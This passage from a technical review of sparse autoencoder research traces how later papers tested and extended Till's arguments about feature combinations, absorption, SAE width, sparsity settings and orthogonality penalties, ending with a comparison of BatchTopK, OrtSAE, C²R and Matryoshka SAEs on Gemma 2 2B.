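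But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The other 45% could be error, or what a dedicated Einstein feature adds beyond science, fame and Germany. If related features point in similar directions, as Bricken and colleagues expected, a meta-SAE could break them into meaningful parts even if the model used each feature separately. Einstein is a scientist in nearly every text that mentions him, so the Einstein latent is closer to the hierarchy in the absorption experiments than to two independent features that happen to occur together. The decomposition is good evidence that latents share structure, but weaker evidence that the model computes with the parts.

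### Did rare features go missing?

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how well SAEs recover features that occur at very different frequencies. They created 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 features active per input. The rarest features occurred in about three in a million inputs and the most common in about 6%. They trained four types of SAE, giving each the correct number of latents and the correct average number of active ones.

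All four autoencoders reconstructed the data fairly well, explaining 71% of its variance. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost exclusively the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active on every input, recovered 43%. Autoencoders could reconstruct the data well while missing most features because, with this spread of frequencies, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature occurrences.

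The outcome is the one Till feared, but the cause must be different, because Korznikov and colleagues made the features occur independently, so no group of them occurred together more often than by chance. Rarity can't be the whole explanation either. When they gave all 3,200 features the same frequency, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three types recovered almost none (BatchTopK found only three).

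Leask and colleagues found signs of missing features in a language model as well. An SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure" that had no close counterpart in an SAE with 768. The narrower SAE reconstructed activations much less accurately when that latent was active, and adding such latents to a narrower SAE generally improved its reconstruction. But a narrow SAE has to leave something out, so this doesn't show that combinations had replaced the missing features.

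Testing Till's explanation requires data with both rare features and features that often occur together. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides such data, with 16,384 artificial features that include hierarchies, correlations and a wide range of frequencies. No type of SAE that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried performed perfectly. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four types on this data. With 20 active latents, the average similarity between a feature and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the rest. These averages don't separate rare features from common ones or count combinations, so they don't show whether common combinations displaced rare features.

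### What Till foresaw

Till's post describes both parts of the absorption mechanism, merged decoder directions and inhibitory encoder weights. Chanin and colleagues found the same mechanism, except that only the general latent has to be inhibited.

Till worried about mislabelled combinations and missing features. Chanin and colleagues thought the main danger was silenced latents, which Till hadn't discussed. A latent that seems to detect some property can fail to fire on particular inputs without any visible sign, so a researcher who used it to watch for deceptive behaviour could miss some cases.

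The emphasis on hierarchy was also new. One of Till's examples was hierarchical, since a text about topology is also a mathematical text, but he treated it as just another set of features that often occur together. The abstract of the 2024 workshop version of the absorption paper also attributed absorption to co-occurring features in general. The final version identifies hierarchy as the cause and adds a proof, which Till's argument lacked. The absorption rate and the evidence from language models were new too.

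Later work has mostly credited others with the prediction about combinations, although Anders and colleagues named Till's post as the source of the hypothesis they tested. Leask and colleagues cited Anders and colleagues, Bricken and colleagues, and a 2024 survey by Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas. *Tree SAE* (2026) traces "feature composition", such as a single latent for "red triangle", to the Anders and Leask papers, and treats absorption as a separate problem. The final absorption paper cites neither Till nor Anders and colleagues.

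Joseph Bloom, who had commented on a draft of Till's post, co-wrote both the absorption paper and the study by Leask and colleagues. An October 2024 LessWrong post on toy models of absorption links to Till's post. Neither fact shows that Till's argument led to the discovery of absorption. Chanin and colleagues present absorption as an explanation for why SAE latents did worse than probes at recognising first letters.

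## Can width, sparsity or an orthogonality penalty solve the problem?

In *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, Till doubted that changing the width or the sparsity coefficient λ would help, and proposed adding a penalty on latents that point in similar directions.

### Width

Nobody knows how many features the model has, so researchers can't set the SAE's number of latents to match. Even if they could, Till expected common combinations to displace rare features. A wider SAE might have room for both, but its extra latents could also learn more combinations of the same features, and researchers would then have to search for the true features among near-duplicates.

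Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They assume that every activation vector is a sum of at most K "atomic" features, drawn from a list that may be much longer than the number of dimensions. The directions must also be distinct enough that different sums of K features don't come out nearly the same. They then consider an SAE with m latents, too few for the whole list, that may use up to K latents per input and reconstructs almost as well as possible. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs that contain feature i, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all features except the m most common. They proved that the SAE recovers feature i whenever

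pᵢ ≥ C·T(m)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m. T(m) shrinks as m grows, so the guarantee extends to rarer features in a wider SAE.

They explain the result with an analogy. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might coin the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree standing alone, they would need a second word meaning "no sidewalk", so it is more efficient to have separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk". The analogy doesn't quite match Till's example, where the SAE keeps the separate features as well as the combined one.

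The theorem's conditions exclude Till's example. It caps the number of active latents instead of using an L1 penalty. If an input may use two latents, a combination latent doesn't improve sparsity, and it uses a latent that could have represented feature 3. The theorem also requires that any two features sometimes occur apart and that their strengths vary over a full range, which excludes the fixed proportions in Till's example. The cap must also match the true number of active features. So the theorem shows that width can help when the sparsity is right, but it doesn't refute Till's argument about the L1 penalty.

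The guarantee is also modest. If a feature's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, the number of features covered grows only with the square root of the SAE's width, m, so doubling that number requires four times the width. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more features than the guarantee covers.

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 73% of the directions for one model and 69% for the other had a match in all five larger SAEs. So many matches would be surprising if latents simply kept splitting as SAEs got wider.

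However, a match required a cosine similarity of only 0.7. At that threshold, a combination of two orthogonal features could narrowly count as a match for one of its parts. When the team compared the latents' activations instead of their directions, 60% and 66% persisted, so loose matching of directions is unlikely to explain the whole result. A common combination could also persist across widths, so persistence doesn't show that a latent is atomic.

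The theory also predicts that a general latent lost to splitting should return in a large enough SAE. Peng and colleagues found an example in latents for the prefix "a":

- At width 512, one latent fired on 88–100% of the inputs in each of four groups with the prefixes "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as".
- At width 2,048, the closest latent to a general "a" fired on only 24% of the "ab" inputs. A more specific latent covered most of them, and its direction was roughly 0.85 times "ab" plus 0.36 times "a".
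- At width 131,072, a general latent fired on 93–100% of each group, alongside separate latents for the four prefixes.

Peng and colleagues use the term "molecules" for combination latents, whose directions are mixed like the one for "ab" and "a". They use molecules to explain clusters of similar latents, much as Till did. But they identified the molecules by treating the latents of the widest SAE as atoms, which assumes part of what needs to be shown.

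The general latent may have come back because the widest SAEs were allowed to be less sparse, not because they were wider. The SAEs up to width 4,096 could use 32 latents per input, while the two widest could use 128. When the team allowed the narrower SAEs 128 as well, the splitting disappeared. They concluded that splitting may come mainly from forcing SAEs to be too sparse. They have yet to test this on the internal activations of models that generate text, which Till was writing about.

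### Sparsity

Till thought that a low λ would let an SAE spread features over arbitrary directions, while a high λ would reward combinations. Bricken and colleagues had tried several values of λ and still found splitting, so he doubted that there was a good value in between.

In *Sparse but Wrong*, David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso found such a middle ground in toy models. Their larger model had 50 orthogonal features with random correlations, and an average of 11 were active at a time. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered all of them. With an L0 of 18, some latents mixed several features, and with an L0 of 5, every latent did. These were BatchTopK SAEs, which let researchers set L0 directly by keeping only the strongest activations in each batch. They had no L1 penalty, so the mixing that Till attributed to that penalty can occur without it.

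At an L0 of 5, the SAE with mixed latents had a reconstruction error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for one built from the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proved that when L0 is too low, an SAE built from the true features isn't at a local minimum of the error, so training moves it away from them.

They showed this in a smaller model with five features, two of them active on average. They started an SAE at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8. One feature was positively correlated with the other four, and the latents for those four each picked up a component of it. When the correlations were negative, the latents picked up a negative component instead. Till doesn't discuss this kind of mixing in his post.

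The damage can be hard to undo. In the larger model, an SAE that started with an L0 of 2 still had many incorrect latents after its L0 rose to 11 during training, though lowering L0 from 20 to 11 worked. The usual way to compare SAEs, by reconstruction error at a given L0, can also favour the wrong one, as the errors of 2.73 and 4.88 show.

Even the correct L0 doesn't guarantee that an SAE will learn rare features, so Till's worry about them remains. In the larger toy model, even the rarest feature occurred in 5% of inputs. Many features were far rarer in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, and most types of SAE found little beyond the most common ones, even with the correct width and average L0.

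For language models, where the true L0 is unknown, *Sparse but Wrong* proposes using the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions as a diagnostic. In the toy model, this average was lowest at the true L0. In the paper's SAEs, which had 32,768 latents and were trained on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the average rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that used only a few latents also worked best around an L0 of 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so they may be mixing features.

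The diagnostic is better at ruling out a low L0 than at finding the correct one. In Gemma, the similarity stayed almost flat over a wide range of L0 values above 200. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed, so one L0 may not suit every latent. Better classification suggests that the latents are more useful, but doesn't show that they match the model's own features.

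*Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) describes an SAE that chooses the number of active latents separately for each input. The paper cites Till for the point that an SAE may miss the true features if its directions aren't nearly orthogonal. When the directions are nearly orthogonal, the squared length of an activation vector is roughly the sum of the squared strengths of its features, so the SAE can add latents until the lengths match. According to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, this method seems to give a much higher L0 than researchers usually consider practical.

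### Till's penalty and its first trials

Till proposed adding the absolute cosine similarities of all pairs of decoder directions to the training loss:

μ·Σ |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)|, summed over all pairs i < j

Here dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i and μ is the weight of the penalty. The diagnostic in *Sparse but Wrong* is the same sum divided by the number of pairs, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use it to choose L0 rather than to train the SAE.

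In the three-feature example, the true directions have no orthogonality penalty, while the combination has a similarity of 0.71 with each of its two parts, for a penalty of 1.41μ. Without this penalty, the combination had the lower loss by 0.0037 when λ = 0.2 and feature 3 was on for 1% of inputs. A μ above about 0.0026 therefore gives the true directions the lower loss.

A high μ could also separate true features whose directions are similar, so Till suggested penalising close pairs heavily and the rest lightly. He also proposed using the penalty to test the assumption that the model's features are close to orthogonal. If the penalty made reconstruction much worse, the assumption was probably false. If the assumption held, the SAE should find features it had previously missed.

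The number of pairs of latents grows with the square of the width, and an SAE with 65,536 latents has about 2.1 billion pairs. Till proposed learning latents in batches and freezing each batch, so that training would compare new latents only with each other and with the frozen ones. A commenter pointed out that the total computation would still grow quadratically, because each new batch would have to be compared with more frozen latents, and Till agreed. Another commenter suggested keeping a list of each latent's nearest neighbours and comparing only those.

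A third idea was to train a second SAE on the errors of the first. In the three-feature example, the first SAE's reconstruction is missing only feature 3, so a second SAE could learn it. But the first SAE would still contain the combination, and Till thought the penalty would remain necessary.

One commenter tried a related penalty on an SAE with 8,192 latents, trained on a one-layer model. The reconstruction score fell from 0.846 to 0.828, while L0 stayed about the same (17 and 18). Unlike Till's penalty, this one was the sum of the average similarity, the average similarity to the nearest neighbour and the highest similarity of any pair. The result suggested that a penalty needn't ruin the reconstruction, but the commenter didn't test whether the latents were closer to true features.

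Anders and colleagues tried the penalty on their colour-and-shape network in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, but it didn't work. They first kept the similarities' signs when averaging them. The four combination latents were already spread evenly around the plane, as the true features would be, so the penalty didn't favour either set.

When the penalty used the absolute values of similarities, as Till had proposed, some latents collapsed onto each other. Suppose two latents point east, one north and one south, and nothing covers west. The absolute similarities between one of the east latents and the other three add up to 1. To reach west, that latent has to turn through north-east, where they add up to 2.12. At west the sum is 1 again, because the absolute value treats opposite directions as identical. Moving the latent to west therefore raises the penalty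 along the way without lowering it in the end.

Anders and colleagues cautioned that the penalty might still work in other models. Their network had to fit four latents into two dimensions, where at most two directions can be orthogonal, so the failure is weak evidence about spaces with thousands of dimensions.

### Later versions of the penalty

*OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) made the idea practical for large SAEs. At each training step, the method randomly divides the latents into groups of 8,192, finds each latent's most similar neighbour in its group, and penalises the square of that similarity. With 65,536 latents, this takes about an eighth as many comparisons as checking every pair. Because the group size is fixed, the computation grows only in proportion to the width. Similar latents still get compared repeatedly, because the groups change at every step. Till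 and a commenter had already discussed using only the nearest neighbour and penalising high similarities more. Unlike Till's formula, OrtSAE's penalty doesn't treat opposite directions as similar.

The main tests used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B at an L0 of 70. Compared with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, OrtSAE had a 65% lower absorption rate and a 15% lower composition rate. The composition rate is the share of variance in the decoder directions that a meta-SAE can explain. Reconstruction was only slightly worse. In layer 20, for example, explained variance fell from 0.843 to 0.836. Interpretability scores were similar.

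The small loss in reconstruction is encouraging by Till's test. But random directions in a large space are also nearly orthogonal and hard for a meta-SAE to compress, so a lower composition rate doesn't show that the latents are true features. The lower absorption rate is stronger evidence because it depends on which latents fire and how they affect the model's output.

Korznikov and colleagues also found that 9% of OrtSAE's latents had no close match in the ordinary SAE. These could be features the ordinary SAE had missed, but the lack of a match alone doesn't show that the model uses them. In another comparison, an ordinary latent for the word "Queen" was close to a sum of two OrtSAE latents, one for "Queen" and one for royal titles. Till had proposed checking for this kind of arithmetic, but the team selected examples where the sum fitted well.

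*Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) uses a formula closer to Till's, which penalises the squared overlaps of all pairs of decoder directions. Squaring makes the penalty 49 times as large for a similarity of 0.7 as for one of 0.1, instead of seven times as large, so small overlaps are penalised relatively little, as Till had suggested.

In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) objected that OrtSAE acts on decoder directions, while absorption depends on which latents fire. They also argued that a uniform penalty can push rare or newly developing latents away from good directions before they have settled. Their penalty measures how active each latent and its nearest neighbour are over a whole batch, then multiplies the result by their squared similarity. The penalty is zero for orthogonal pairs and largest for similar pairs that fire often and strongly.

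The measure of a latent's activity is the square root of the sum of its squared activations. Suppose a general feature occurs alone on 80 inputs and together with a specific one on 20, always at strength 1. The two latents' measures add up to 14.5 if each feature has its own latent, and to 15.3 if the specific latent absorbs the general feature. Absorption lowers the L1 sum, however, from 120 to 108. The C²R penalty therefore counteracts the incentive for absorption. Jin and colleagues prove this under a condition that held for 88% of the absorbed pairs they checked. They also warn that the penalty may suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately similar.

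Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, also criticised OrtSAE for treating all pairs alike. Levinson trained a small meta-SAE alongside the main one and penalised any latent whose direction the meta-SAE could easily rebuild from a few shared parts. On GPT-2 large, this reduced the average correlation between latents' firing by 7.5% and improved an automated interpretability score by 7.6%, but raised the reconstruction error by 9.3%. With the strongest penalty, the correlation rose by 3–4% and the error by 13–20%. Levinson attributed the worse results to an overly strong penalty, which separates directions even when their similarity reflects real structure in the data.

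Lower correlation between latents is a questionable goal if Till is right. Features that often occur together should have latents that often fire together, and a combination latent removes this correlation. Levinson's examples also look more like splitting than its reversal. A single latent for "cookies" became separate latents for food and for web browsers. This makes the latents easier to interpret, but on Till's account, "cookies" in writing about the web could be a combination of a word and a topic.

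### Tied weights and Matryoshka SAEs

Another option is to tie the encoder and decoder weights. With orthogonal features, this rules out the inhibitory weights that both Till's combinations and absorption need. But the encoder also needs inhibitory weights to correct for interference. If two features have a similarity of 0.3, each tied latent picks up 0.3 of the other feature and can't cancel it without a higher threshold, which also weakens the latent's response to its own feature.

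Matryoshka SAEs, which Bart Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, arrange latents in nested groups and require each group to reconstruct the input without the latents outside it. The smallest group can't rely on specific latents outside it, so it has to learn general ones. Jin and colleagues compared this design with the orthogonality penalties on Gemma 2 2B, averaging five training runs of each. In the table, a higher output score means the reconstruction changes the model's predictions less.

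| SAE | Output score | Similarity to nearest latent | Absorption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.9621 | 0.333 | 0.191 |
| OrtSAE | 0.9615 | 0.104 | 0.082 |
| C²R | 0.9628 | 0.099 | 0.066 |
| Matryoshka | 0.9597 | 0.187 | 0.036 |

Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption, although their latents were less orthogonal than those of OrtSAE or C²R. The difference in absorption between OrtSAE and C²R was within the variation between runs. According to Korznikov and colleagues, Matryoshka SAEs take about 50% more computation than ordinary ones, and in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B their explained variance was 0.811, compared with 0.843 for BatchTopK. Their small inner groups can also merge correlated features because they have too few latents to represent each feature separately.
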